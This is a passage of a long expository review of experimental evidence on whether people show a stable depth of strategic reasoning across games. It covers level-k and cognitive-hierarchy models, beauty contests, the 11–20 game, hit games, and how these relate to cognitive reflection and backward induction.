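# Is there a stable personal level of strategic reasoning, and how does it relate to cognitive reflection and backward induction?

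## Levels of reasoning, backward induction and the cognitive tests

Strategic reasoning is reasoning about a choice whose best option depends on what other people choose. Game theorists call such a situation a game, whether it is chess or an auction. Their standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. To reach it, each player must choose the best reply to what they expect the others to do, and those expectations must be correct. People who are new to a game often don't reach equilibrium. Since the mid-1990s, experimental economists have described how these people reason by counting steps. A player who picks without reasoning about the others takes no steps, a player who works out the best reply to that pick takes one, and a player who works out the best reply to that reply takes two. The number of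 steps inferred from a person's choice or explanation is their depth of reasoning in that game.

People differ in their depth of reasoning. The question is whether this depth is a stable personal trait or depends on the game and the opponent. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, explain why the answer matters for prediction. If depth persists, an estimate from one game helps to forecast the same person's play in a new one, but if it varies unpredictably, the estimate doesn't help. A related question is whether depth of reasoning is the same ability that short tests of reflection, memory and puzzle-solving measure, or the one that people need to solve a sequential game by working backward from its end.

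### The level-k model and the beauty contest

The level-k model sorts players into types. A level-0 player does not reason strategically, and either picks at random or takes whatever option stands out. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, which means choosing the option that pays most if everybody else is a level-0 player. A level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) extends the definition to games that the same players play repeatedly, where a level-0 player picks at random among plans for the whole repeated game.

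The best-known application is the beauty contest, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Nagel (1995) ran the laboratory version with groups of 15 to 18 people in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each player writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to p times the average of all the numbers, where p is a fraction that everyone knows.

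Take p = 2/3. Numbers picked at random average 50, so 50 stands for level 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and so guesses 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8, level 4 gives 9.9, and in general level k gives 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0. (A player's own number also moves the average a little. Nagel ignored this, since her subjects gave no sign of computing it.)

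Zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose some equilibrium contained a positive number, and consider the highest number anyone picks. Two-thirds of the average must be below it, so the player who picked it would have a better chance of winning with a lower number, which can't happen in an equilibrium.

A player can also reach zero by discarding bad options. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no player loses by ruling out everything above that. If all players do so, the ceiling drops to 44.4, then to 29.6, and so on. This process starts from 100, while the level-k model starts from 50, so their steps give different numbers.

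In Nagel's first round with p = 2/3, the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Nearly half of the guesses were close to one or two steps from 50, and at most a tenth were three or more steps away. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average, 36.56, for the initial proposals of 72 University of Virginia students who played the same game.

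Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed one assumption of the level-k model. In their cognitive-hierarchy version, a step-k player does not believe that everyone else stands exactly one step below. Such a player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, from 0 to k minus 1, in the right relative proportions, but overlooks the possibility that anyone else reasons as far or further. The frequencies of the types follow a Poisson distribution:

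f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take k steps, and τ is the average number of steps. Each share is τ/k times the one before it, so players who take many steps are rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this decline by the limits of working memory, because each further step requires a player to repeat all the computations of the lower steps and then combine them. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games.

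The two versions can assign different levels to the same guess. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player in the beauty contest expects 40 percent of the others to be at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. Their average guess would be 40, so the step-2 player guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. A step-3 player guesses 23.9, and further steps lower the guess very little, while level 3 in the level-k model is 14.8. A guess of 24 is therefore close to level 2 in the level-k model but to step 3 in the other.

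A player's number also depends on where the reasoning starts. Wang and colleagues asked each player to send a teammate a proposed number with a written argument for it, and trained raters then looked for the belief from which the argument began. They could identify such a belief for 35 of the 72 players. These beliefs averaged 57.6, and only 13 were exactly 50. A player who thinks that unreflective players will average 75 and takes two steps from there arrives at 33.3, the same number as a player who takes one step from 50. A researcher who saw only the number would put the first player's depth of reasoning at one.

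### The 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to remove most of these ambiguities. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other player also receives a 20-shekel bonus. The obvious request for a player who ignores the opponent is 20, because it guarantees the largest amount that can be requested. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39 shekels. The best response to 19 is 18, and the best response to 18 is 17. Requests of 20, 19, 18 and 17 thus correspond to levels 0, 1, 2 and 3.

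The arithmetic is simple, and 19 remains the level-1 request even if level-0 players choose at random. The best request in this game can also stay the same when a player is unsure what the opponent will do. A player who expects more than 52.5 percent of the others to ask for 19, and the rest to ask for 20, should still ask for 18. In the beauty contest, any change in the expected average changes the best guess.

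Of the 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who played the basic version, 6 percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. When Arad and Rubinstein asked for explanations afterwards, almost all of the students who had chosen 17, 18 or 19 described best-response steps. The remaining fifth, who asked for 16 or less, often said that they had guessed, and only one of them described four steps. A request of 13 is therefore formally a level-7 choice but not good evidence of seven steps of thought. Equally, a cautious player may think a good deal and still ask for 20, because each step down gives up a guaranteed shekel.

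### Backward induction and the hit game

In both of these games, everyone chooses at once. Games in which players move in turn and can see all earlier moves can instead be solved by backward induction. This method starts with the last move, where the player only has to compare final payoffs. Replacing that move with the outcome of the player's choice leaves a game one move shorter. *Experience and abstract reasoning in learning backward induction* (2012) explains that repeating this step back to the first move gives a complete strategy for every player.

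The hit game is a short test of backward induction. In *Experience and insight in the race game*, Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov had players take turns pushing a marker forward, and the player who put it on the final position won. In *Cognitive Ability and Strategic Sophistication*, Carpenter, Graham and Wolf (2012) used "Hit 15", in which two players take turns adding 1, 2 or 3 chips to a basket, and whoever places the fifteenth chip wins.

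Backward induction starts from the end of the game. A player who finds 12, 13 or 14 chips in the basket can reach 15 at once. A player who finds 11 can only make the total 12, 13 or 14, and so loses to a competent opponent. The game therefore reduces to a race to 11 and, by the same argument, to a race to 7 and then to 3. The first player can win by adding 3 chips and then answering every move of x chips with 4 − x.

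The gap between the key totals, the ones a player must reach to force a win, equals the smallest move plus the largest. With a target of 17 and moves of 1 to 4, the key totals are 2, 7, 12 and 17. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used a race to 100. With moves of 1 to 9, the key totals are the multiples of ten, so the second player can force a win. With moves of 1 to 10, they are 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89 and 100, so the first player can force a win.

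Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, measure the depth of reasoning a hit game requires by the number of correct choices the winner must make, which is four in Hit 15. This number is not a level in the level-k model. A level-1 player who starts in a winning position and faces random moves already has reason to play the perfect strategy, so the model cannot distinguish a person who solves only short hit games from one who solves long ones. Levitt and colleagues add that the task is not backward induction in the strictest sense, because players need only trace back their own target totals, without working out the opponent's best move at each turn.

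### When beliefs about the opponent matter

In Hit 15, a player who brings the total to 11 will beat any opponent if they make no later mistakes. Grehl and Tutić say that a player in a winning position has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better against any opponent. The dominance is only weak because a player who makes a wrong move may still win if the opponent is careless. The loser gets nothing and the players have no joint surplus to protect, so a taste for fairness or cooperation gives little reason to play differently. Only a player in a losing position has reason to think about the opponent, because that player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake.

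In the beauty contest, by contrast, a player who follows the reasoning to its end and writes down 0 almost never wins, as Carpenter and colleagues note. If the group's average is 36.73, the target is 24.5, and anyone near that number beats the player who chose 0. To win, a player has to judge how far the others will reason and stop one step beyond them.

This dependence on beliefs disappears when only two people play, but returns with three. If two players guess x and y, with x the lower, the target is (x + y)/3. That is below the midpoint of their guesses, so the lower guess always wins and 0 cannot lose.

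Not every sequential game removes them, either. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass while the total at stake grows. Stopping pays a player more than passing if the other then stops, but less if the other also passes. The last player does best to stop, so the player before should stop first. By backward induction, the first player should stop immediately. In Levitt and colleagues' version, stopping immediately leaves the players with $4 and $1, while passing to the end gives them $256 and $64. Even a player who can reason backwards has good reason to pass if they expect the other to pass. Passing is therefore poor evidence that a player cannot reason backwards, and the hit game is the cleaner measure of that ability.

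### Capacity and expressed level

A person's choice in a game may understate their ability to reason, because it also depends on what they believe about the other players. Capacity is the largest number of steps of reasoning that the person could carry out in a game, whatever those beliefs are. Expressed level is the level that their behaviour shows. In their version of the level-k model, Georganas and colleagues give each player both a capacity and a level, with the capacity as an upper bound. Capacity may vary between games, because some are harder to work through, but it does not depend on the opponent. Expressed level may vary with both the game and the opponent.

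In the 11–20 game, a player who can reason four steps and one who can reason only two will both ask for 18 if they expect their opponent to ask for 19, so that single choice can't distinguish them. The level a player's choice shows is at best a lower bound on the player's capacity, and it isn't even that if the choice was a lucky guess.

Experimenters can get around this problem by using a game in which beliefs about the other player don't affect the best move, such as the hit game from a winning position. They can also control those beliefs. In another task, Grehl and Tutić replaced the human co-players with a computer program and told participants that it reasoned perfectly. Mistakes against the program suggest limited ability, as long as participants understand and believe what they were told.

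### The cognitive tests

Tests of individual ability have no opponent. The one that appears most often alongside these games is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced with three questions in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. The questions are shown here, slightly reworded.

| Question | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
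| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How many minutes do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Lily pads on a lake double in area every day and cover it after 48 days. On which day did they cover half? | Day 24 | Day 47 |

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, for a total of $1.10. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. In the second problem, each machine takes five minutes to make one widget, regardless of how many machines are running. In the third, the patch doubles daily, so it covers half the lake one day before it covers the whole lake.

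Frederick says the test measures the ability or disposition to reflect on a question and resist the first answer that comes to mind. There is fairly good evidence that a wrong answer does come first. Most errors are the tempting answers. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often written 10 cents and crossed it out, while nobody had crossed out 5 cents in favour of 10. People who got the problem wrong estimated that 92 percent of people would solve it, while those who got it right estimated 62 percent. People also do better on a similar problem whose numbers are less likely to prompt a quick wrong answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and differ in price by 13 cents.

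Carpenter and colleagues instead read the test as a measure of how readily people recognise correct answers without effort. The crossed-out answers fit Frederick's account better, though some people may well see the right answer at once. Scores run only from 0 to 3, so the test sorts people into four broad groups. Across Frederick's 3,428 respondents, the mean was 1.24, with a third solving none of the problems and 17 percent solving all three.

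Working memory is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. In a digit-span test, the examiner presents increasingly long strings of digits, and the score reflects the longest string the person can repeat, in some versions in reverse order. In an n-back test, items appear one after another, and the person indicates whether the current item matches the one that appeared n places earlier. This requires continually updating memory as well as storing items. Working memory is plausibly connected to strategic reasoning, because a player who works out a level-3 choice has to keep the level-1 and level-2 choices in mind.

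Matrix tests measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new reasoning problems. The test-taker sees a pattern of shapes with one piece missing and picks the piece that completes it. The standard version of Raven's matrices, which Carpenter and colleagues used, has sixty such puzzles of increasing difficulty and requires almost no language or learned knowledge.

### What a stable level could mean

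People who disagree about whether depth of reasoning is stable may mean different things by "stable". Georganas and colleagues, whose own results differed between two families of games, set out several restrictions that a level-k model could place on behaviour across games. The strictest is that a person has the same level in every game and against every opponent. A weaker one is that people keep the same ranking. If Anne reasons at least as deeply as Bob in one game when both have the same information, she does so in every other game too, although both may reason more deeply in easy games than in hard ones. This applies only to first encounters with a game, since practice in one could easily change the ranking. A still weaker restriction is that levels are positively correlated across games, so people who reason more deeply than average in one game tend to do so in another, with many exceptions.

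Invented levels for four people show how far apart these claims are.

| Person | Level in game A | Game B, same level | Game B, same ranking only | Game B, positive correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth column, everyone reasons one step deeper in game B than in game A. Assuming that people keep their level from game A would give the wrong level for all four, but would correctly predict who reasons more deeply in every pair. In the last column, nobody keeps their level and two of the six pairs change order, yet the correlation between the games is still 0.6, which psychologists would count as substantial for such short measures. A trait can therefore exist without a fixed level, and evidence against a fixed level does not rule out the weaker claims that people keep their rank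 or that their levels correlate across games.

The last column also shows that the distribution of levels in a group can stay the same even when its members change levels. Each game has one person at each level from 0 to 3, but all four people have moved. Camerer and colleagues' finding that a similar average number of steps fits many different games is therefore evidence about populations. Only repeated measurements of the same people can show whether the same individuals are at the top and the bottom each time.

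## The case for a stable personal level

Stable levels would be useful to economists who work with level-k models. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the field, reports that these models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does. If each person's level carried over from game to game, a short laboratory game could help forecast the same person's first bid in an auction. Georganas and colleagues add that a psychological test might even predict a lasting level, without any game.

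### Twelve matrix games

Stahl and Wilson's *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995) is a rare early test of whether individuals keep their type. Participants played twelve matrix games without feedback. In each game, a table showed what each player would earn for every combination of choices. Each player had three options, and both faced the same payoffs. Stahl and Wilson allowed for levels 0, 1 and 2, a type that plays the equilibrium, and a "worldly" type that knows about the other four and thinks nobody else does. They also looked for a sixth type that accounts for all the types, including its own, but found little sign of it.

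They estimated each person's type from nine of the games, then calculated the probability of that type given the person's choices in the other three. They classified a person as stable if this probability was at least 15 percent, and 35 of the 48 participants met that threshold.

The threshold is lenient. If a person's three choices fitted all five types equally well, each type would have a probability of 20 percent, or 17 percent with six types, so someone whose choices gave no evidence about their type would count as stable. So would some people whose choices fitted a different type better. For example, if all types start out equally likely, and the three choices are five times as likely under another type as under the original one and impossible under the rest, the original type still has a probability of 1/(1 + 5), or 17 percent. The 13 people who failed must have made choices that were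 clear evidence against their earlier type. Georganas and colleagues prefer to estimate types separately in two sets of games and compare the results, which is a harder test to pass.

### Sixteen guessing games

With only three options per game, different types often make the same choice. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) avoids this problem by using games with hundreds of possible answers, and it provides the most impressive evidence for stable types. Each of two players has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their own target times their partner's guess, and the computer moves any guess outside the player's limits to the nearest limit. The limits and targets change from game to game, so players can't reuse an earlier answer. Eighty-eight people played sixteen of these games, with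 a new partner each time and no feedback.

In one game, the player has limits of 300 and 900 and a target of 0.7, while the partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.3. The types guess as follows.

| Type | What the player expects the partner to guess | The player's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 500, the midpoint of the partner's limits | 0.7 × 500 = 350 |
| Level 2 | 780, which is 1.3 times the midpoint of the player's limits | 0.7 × 780 = 546 |
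| Level 3 | 455, which is 1.3 times the level-1 guess of 350 | 0.7 × 455 = 318.5 |
| Equilibrium | 390, which is 1.3 times the player's lower limit | 0.7 × 390 = 273, raised to the limit of 300 |

Of the 88 participants, 43 made the exact guess of a single type, to within half a point, in at least seven of the sixteen games. Luck is very unlikely to produce so many exact matches. Of these 43, twenty matched level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. The level-1 group made the exact level-1 guess 68 percent of the time, and the level-2 group made the exact level-2 guess 72 percent of the time. Three people matched their type in all sixteen games.

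Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which information people looked at. For 71 of the participants, the limits and targets were hidden in boxes on the screen. They had to click the boxes open one at a time and could not take notes. A level-1 player needs only their own target and their partner's limits. A level-2 player must first work out what a level-1 partner would guess, so they also need the partner's target and their own limits. The clicks therefore give some evidence of how a person arrived at a guess.

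Costa-Gomes and Crawford could reliably classify 55 of the 88 participants using guesses and clicks together, compared with 58 using guesses alone. The 55 include 12 of the 17 participants who had seen all the numbers openly and so had no clicks to analyse. The clicks mostly supported the types that the guesses suggested, but this support is weaker than it may seem, because the guesses had nearly six times as much influence as the clicks on the combined estimate. The two sometimes conflicted, as with one participant who made nine exact level-1 guesses but clicked in a pattern that fitted a different rule better. Costa-Gomes and Crawford think this person was a level-1 player who opened the right boxes in an order that their model did not allow for.

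These results have limits as evidence for a trait. Costa-Gomes and Crawford assumed that each person followed one type in all sixteen games, and did not test this by comparing some games with others. The assumption looks reasonable for the 43 people with many exact guesses. For the people they could not classify, Costa-Gomes and Crawford doubt that any model would do much better than random guessing. The results also leave out about a fifth of the people who came to the main sessions, most of whom failed a test of understanding and a few of whom withdrew. The people who remained may have been unusually consistent.

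Even some of the players who fit a type most clearly played differently in different games. In the nine games where the equilibrium and level-3 guesses differ, the eight equilibrium players missed the equilibrium in 44 of their 72 guesses, always in the direction of level 3. They missed more often when one player's target was above 1 and the other's was below it. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that many of these players were mixing two rules.

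Georganas and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Chen and others, who tracked players' eye movements in guessing games on a two-dimensional grid. When the experimenters repeatedly redrew each player's data at random, only 8 of 17 players kept their original level in at least 95 percent of the draws. So about half the players did not have a firm level even within one kind of game.

### Earlier and later games

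One way to test stability is to measure people twice and see whether the same people have higher levels each time. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005), in *Cognitive Hierarchy*, had people play 22 matrix games in a fixed order and assigned each person a level using the model in which each player expects a mixture of lower levels. Camerer later told Georganas and colleagues that people's average level in the first half of the games explained 37 percent of the variation in their average level in the second half (R² = 0.37), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

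That is substantial, particularly as chance errors in both halves would tend to lower the correlation. But average levels were higher in the second eleven games than in the first eleven, which Georganas and colleagues attribute to learning by doing, so people's positions relative to one another were more stable than their levels. The correlation is also between averages over eleven games, and predicting one choice from one earlier choice would normally be much less accurate.

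### Beliefs and choices

The evidence so far on people's levels comes mainly from their choices. Danz, Fehr and Kübler (2012), in *Information and beliefs in a repeated normal-form game*, also asked people what they expected the other player to do. Someone who expects a level-1 choice from the other player has the beliefs of a level-2 player, so a person's level can be estimated from stated beliefs as well as from choices. According to *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Danz and colleagues made the two estimates separately and found that they largely agreed for the same person, though less so for people at lower levels.

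This is good evidence that levels describe something about how people think, because random choices would not line up with stated beliefs in this way. It is weaker evidence of a trait, because both estimates come from the same game, and anyone who best responds to their own stated belief will show the same level in both. People did so 63 percent of the time in this experiment, according to Wolff and Folli (2024), while a person choosing at random among three options would do so about a third of the time.

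Levels also rose with practice. When participants learned what had happened in the previous round, strategic play increased by 15 percent over time and higher-level beliefs by 18 percent. Without that feedback, the increases were 2 and 6 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant. A level measured in the first round may therefore no longer be accurate by the last, although people could still keep their rank if everyone improved at a similar rate.

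Wolff (2023) found a habit that carries over between two games, one of which was the 11–20 game. About a quarter of people expected their opponents' choices to cluster around the middle of the available options, and they seemed to use a rule of thumb to turn this belief into a choice. Wolff identified these people by their beliefs in one game and used that to predict their behaviour in the other. This supports lasting personal differences in how people approach games, but the difference here is in how people form beliefs, not in how many steps of reasoning they take.

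### A score for strategic ability

In *Assessing Actual Strategic Behavior to Construct a Measure of Strategic Ability*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Mattiassi (2019) tried to build a general score, named the Strategic Quotient by analogy with IQ, from people's play in very different games. They gave ten games to 187 students at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and scored most answers by how well they did against the other students' choices.

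Students' play in eight simpler games determined the score's four components. Two of these, optimisation and iteration, concern rationality. Optimisation is the ability to find the best action in a fixed situation. Iteration, which the beauty contest helped measure, is the ability to take into account that other people are choosing too. The other two, judging what other people want and judging how well they reason, concern what Bilancini and colleagues call mentalization. In one game used to measure mentalization, students guessed how the others had answered earlier questions about risk and patience, and how many had solved some short puzzles.

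Bilancini and colleagues then used two harder games to validate the score. In one, an army commander can burn the bridges behind his own troops before he and his opponent each decide whether to attack or retreat. The other is a short centipede game. Success in these two games had a correlation of 0.20 with a simple sum of the scores in the eight easier games and 0.30 with a sum of the four components. The component score remained a significant predictor after they controlled for the students' results on the CRT, a Raven's test and a personality questionnaire.

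So success in some games helps predict success in others. Bilancini and colleagues call these correlations strong, but that overstates them, since they account for only 4 and 9 percent of the variation. A single answer was almost as good a predictor as the full score. In one version of the beauty contest, students played against a program that always made the best choice, and how close a student's number came to the correct answer had a correlation of 0.29 with success in the harder games.

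The score is also a poor measure of any single ability. Its Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when people who do well on one part of a test also tend to do well on the others, was only 0.36. Bilancini and colleagues expected a low value because they designed the games to measure different skills, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes to find one personal level behind all strategic behaviour.

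The iteration component, which drew on three games, is closer to depth of reasoning, and its results are somewhat better. Scores in the beauty contest correlated at 0.35 with scores in a game in which one player picks a weapon and must anticipate where the other will then aim. Scores in that weapon game correlated at 0.20 with scores in a bargaining game. Scores in the beauty contest and the bargaining game were not significantly correlated.

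Bilancini and colleagues acknowledge several faults in the test. One of the simpler games was so easy that 92 percent of students got full marks, and many students seem to have misunderstood the last part of the centipede game. Two games are a narrow basis for validating a general score, and the researchers suggest adding auctions, bargaining and voting. A student's score also depends on who else takes the test, so it measures success against other students at one university. Students were not paid for good answers, and the test was long enough that some may have stopped thinking carefully before the end.

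### How similar the games were

Apart from the work of Wolff and of Bilancini and colleagues, this evidence compares people's play only within a single game or across games of one kind, which makes it hard to tell a lasting depth of reasoning from a routine. In the guessing games, a level-1 player multiplies their own target by the midpoint of the partner's limits. Someone who settles on this formula in the first game can apply it to the new limits and targets in the next fifteen without thinking about the partner again. The same person might reason differently in a game where the formula has no use. Georganas and colleagues compared two families of games and found that levels were moderately stable within one family but not within the other.

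A further limitation is that Costa-Gomes and Crawford's participants played all their games in one session of less than three hours. Their consistency shows that many people can keep to one way of reasoning for that long, but a trait would also have to show up when the same people came back weeks later.

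## The case that depth of reasoning depends on the game

Giving the same people different kinds of games is a stricter test of whether each person has a stable level of reasoning. Georganas and colleagues had 116 Ohio State University undergraduates play four "undercutting games", which the researchers invented for the experiment, and six two-person guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used. The students also took five short quizzes, so the researchers could see whether scores on ability tests predicted their levels.

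### Undercutting games and guessing games

In the first undercutting game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. If one player chooses 5, 6 or 7, the other wins $10 from them by choosing 4. If one chooses 2, 3 or 4, the other wins by choosing the number one lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 1, which earns them $1 each.

A level-1 player expects the opponent to pick a number at random and chooses 4, which beats three of the seven possible numbers and loses only to 3. A level-2 player therefore chooses 3, a level-3 player chooses 2, and anyone who takes four or more steps chooses 1. A single choice is enough to suggest a player's level. The other three games have the same structure but different number ranges or stakes.

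Each student played both roles in each of three different guessing games, in which players again tried to guess a given multiple of their partner's guess.

Students received no feedback, and they could revise their choices up to four times after finishing all ten games. This made them less likely to reason more deeply in the later games just because they had practised on the earlier ones. Georganas and colleagues then gave each student the type that best fitted their choices, from level 0 to level 3 or the equilibrium. They did this once for each game and once for each family of games.

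The mix of types was similar in all four undercutting games, with many students at level 1, level 2 and the equilibrium. It varied widely across the guessing games, with less than 1 percent of students at level 0 in one game and 43 percent in another. The share at the equilibrium ranged from 2 to 25 percent.

### Keeping a level and keeping a rank

Georganas and colleagues measured stability with what they call constant-level prediction accuracy, which is how often a forecaster would be right by predicting that a person's level in one game will be the same in another. If everybody kept their level, the accuracy would be 100 percent.

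The accuracy would not be zero even if levels were random, because two random levels sometimes match. Across the four undercutting games, 6.7 percent of the assigned types were level 0, 31.0 percent level 1, 22.4 percent level 2, 7.1 percent level 3 and 32.8 percent the equilibrium. The chance that two independent draws from this mix match is the sum of the squared shares:

0.067² + 0.310² + 0.224² + 0.071² + 0.328² = 0.263

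The benchmark for the undercutting games is 26.3 percent. Georganas and colleagues also took every pair of students who were at different levels in both games, and divided the number of pairs that swapped rank between games by the number that kept it. This ratio should be close to 0 if ranks are stable and close to 1 if levels are random.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance | Pairs that swapped rank | Pairs that kept their rank | Ratio |
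|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 13.2% | 45.3% | 0.29 |
| Between guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 19.9% | 22.2% | 0.89 |
| Between the two families | 27.3% | 29.4% | 25.0% | 22.7% | 1.10 |

Across the undercutting games, students kept their level more than twice as often as chance would predict, and pairs of students kept their relative rank more than three times as often as they swapped it. None of 10,000 simulations with random levels produced results this stable. In the guessing games, accuracy was statistically above chance, but only by 3.6 percentage points, which is of little use for forecasting.

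Students had the same level in both families of games no more often than chance would predict. Of the 31 students at level 2 in the undercutting games, only 5 were at level 2 in the guessing games, and 16 were at level 1. (The published share of students who kept their level is 27.3 percent, but the percentages in the researchers' table of these changes imply 29 of 116, or 25 percent. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) Students' ranks relative to each other weren't stable either. If Anne had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Anne to have the higher level in the guessing games.

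Georganas and colleagues also found that students' levels did not shift in a common direction between the families of games. When two students both changed level, they moved in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction. One student's change therefore did not help predict another's, as it would have if everyone had, for instance, reasoned less deeply in a harder game.

This evidence against a general trait has an important weakness. A student's level in one guessing game barely predicted their level in another, so it could hardly have predicted their level in an undercutting game. The lack of correlation between the two types of game might mean that depth of reasoning depends on the game, or that these six games measured it badly.

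### What the quizzes predicted

The five quizzes were ten questions from a practice test by Mensa, the high-IQ society; an "eye gaze" test, in which people name the emotion shown in a photo of someone's eyes; a digit-span test; the CRT; and the takeover game, a puzzle in which a person bids for a company whose owner will sell only if the company is worth less than the bid. Any positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero.

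The IQ, digit-span and takeover scores did not predict students' overall levels in either family of games. The paper's summary links level-1 play to poor short-term memory, but the relationship between digit span and overall level was far from significant in both the undercutting games (p = 0.73) and the guessing games (p = 0.82).

In the undercutting games, students at levels 0 and 1 scored lower on the eye-gaze test than those at level 2 or the equilibrium. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people who find it hard to read others' minds may also be less able to consider other people's strategies. That is plausible, but eye-gaze scores predicted nothing in the guessing games.

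CRT scores differed between levels only in the guessing games, where level-2 students unexpectedly scored higher than those at level 3 or the equilibrium. One explanation is that level 2 was the most profitable level, since most of the other students were at level 1. The CRT was also the only quiz that predicted how much a student would earn on average against the others. It may therefore have measured how well people choose rather than how many steps of reasoning they take.

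Neither result is strong. With five quizzes and two families of games, Georganas and colleagues ran ten main tests. The two significant ones had p-values of 0.015 and 0.010, above the 0.005 threshold that a standard correction for ten tests would require. Only 12 students were at level 2 in the guessing games.

Students also chose a number in each game against each of three opponents: a random student, the student with the highest total quiz score and the student with the lowest. They played the equilibrium more often against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer in the undercutting games, but the opponent made no clear difference in the guessing games. No quiz predicted how much a student would adjust to the opponent.

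The students who played the equilibrium in the undercutting games were the least likely to adjust to their opponent. If they had simply been the most able reasoners, many should have dropped to a lower level against a weak opponent. Georganas and colleagues suspect that these students stubbornly followed the equilibrium whoever they faced.

### Games designed to reveal a change of level

These results depend on a statistical method for assigning levels. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, used games in which a change of level is visible directly in the choices. At the University of Valencia, 224 undergraduates played four games in each of five classes, without feedback. In every game, two players each chose a multiple of ten from 110 to 200.

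One class was the traveler's dilemma, in which each player claims an amount of money. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who claimed less also gets a bonus, and the other pays a penalty. A player's bonus and penalty are equal, either 20 or 80, but the amount can differ between players. With either amount, the best reply to any claim above 110 is to claim ten less.

The two amounts should not affect a level-0 player's claim, so a level-1 player responds only to their own amount. A level-2 player expects this and undercuts the rival by ten, so their claim depends only on the rival's amount. The pattern alternates at higher levels, so nobody with a fixed level should respond to both amounts. The table shows the predicted claims if level-0 players choose at random, alongside the students' average claims from an earlier version of the paper.

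| Own amount | Rival's amount | Level-1 claim | Level-2 claim | Average claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160 or 170 | 150 or 160 | 167.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 or 170 | 110 | 157.2 |
| 80 | 20 | 110 | 150 or 160 | 134.2 |
| 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 | 129.5 |

The averages vary with both amounts, though more with the player's own. That could happen if most students were at level 1 and some at level 2, so the test has to use data on individuals.

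Two other classes of games allow the same test. In a price-setting game, the player with the lower price earns that price and the other earns 20 or 80 percent of it. In an effort game, both players earn the lower of their two efforts, minus 20 or 80 percent of their own effort.

Cooper and colleagues called a student strongly consistent with level 1 in a class of games if the student's choice moved in the predicted direction both times their own amount changed and never moved in the level-2 direction when the rival's amount changed. In an average class, 20 percent of students met this standard for level 1 and 2 percent met the matching standard for level 2. Only one of the 224 students was strongly consistent in all three classes. Under a looser standard that ignores additional responses to the other amount, 24 percent were consistent with level 1 in all three classes.

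The strong standard is very demanding, because a student fails it by slipping once. A student with a 90 percent chance of giving the right response in each comparison, independently of the others, would pass all twelve only 28 percent of the time (0.9^12). Even so, that is far more than one student in 224.

Cooper and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone makes some random errors and people either have a fixed level or switch between levels. They estimated that 43 percent of students drew a new level for every game, while 46 percent drew one level for each class of games and kept it for all four games in that class. About 10 percent had a fixed level of 1, and almost nobody had a fixed level of 0 or 2.

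89 percent of students changed level at some point, but more than half kept the same level within a class of games. This result is milder than the direct count and similar to what Georganas and colleagues found in their undercutting games. It also allows for some differences between people, because the model describes how often a switcher uses each level, and some people may use high levels more often than others.

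### Explanations that Cooper and colleagues reject

Confusion or fatigue could also make choices inconsistent. Tired or confused students should have made many obviously bad choices in the last two types of game, a version of the 11–20 game and an auction in which everyone pays their bid. When the amount at stake was 20, some choices in these games were worse than another option whatever the rival did, and students avoided them 92 percent of the time in the 11–20 game and 98 percent in the auction. This rules out widespread random play, although avoiding a bad bid is easier than working out a level-2 price.

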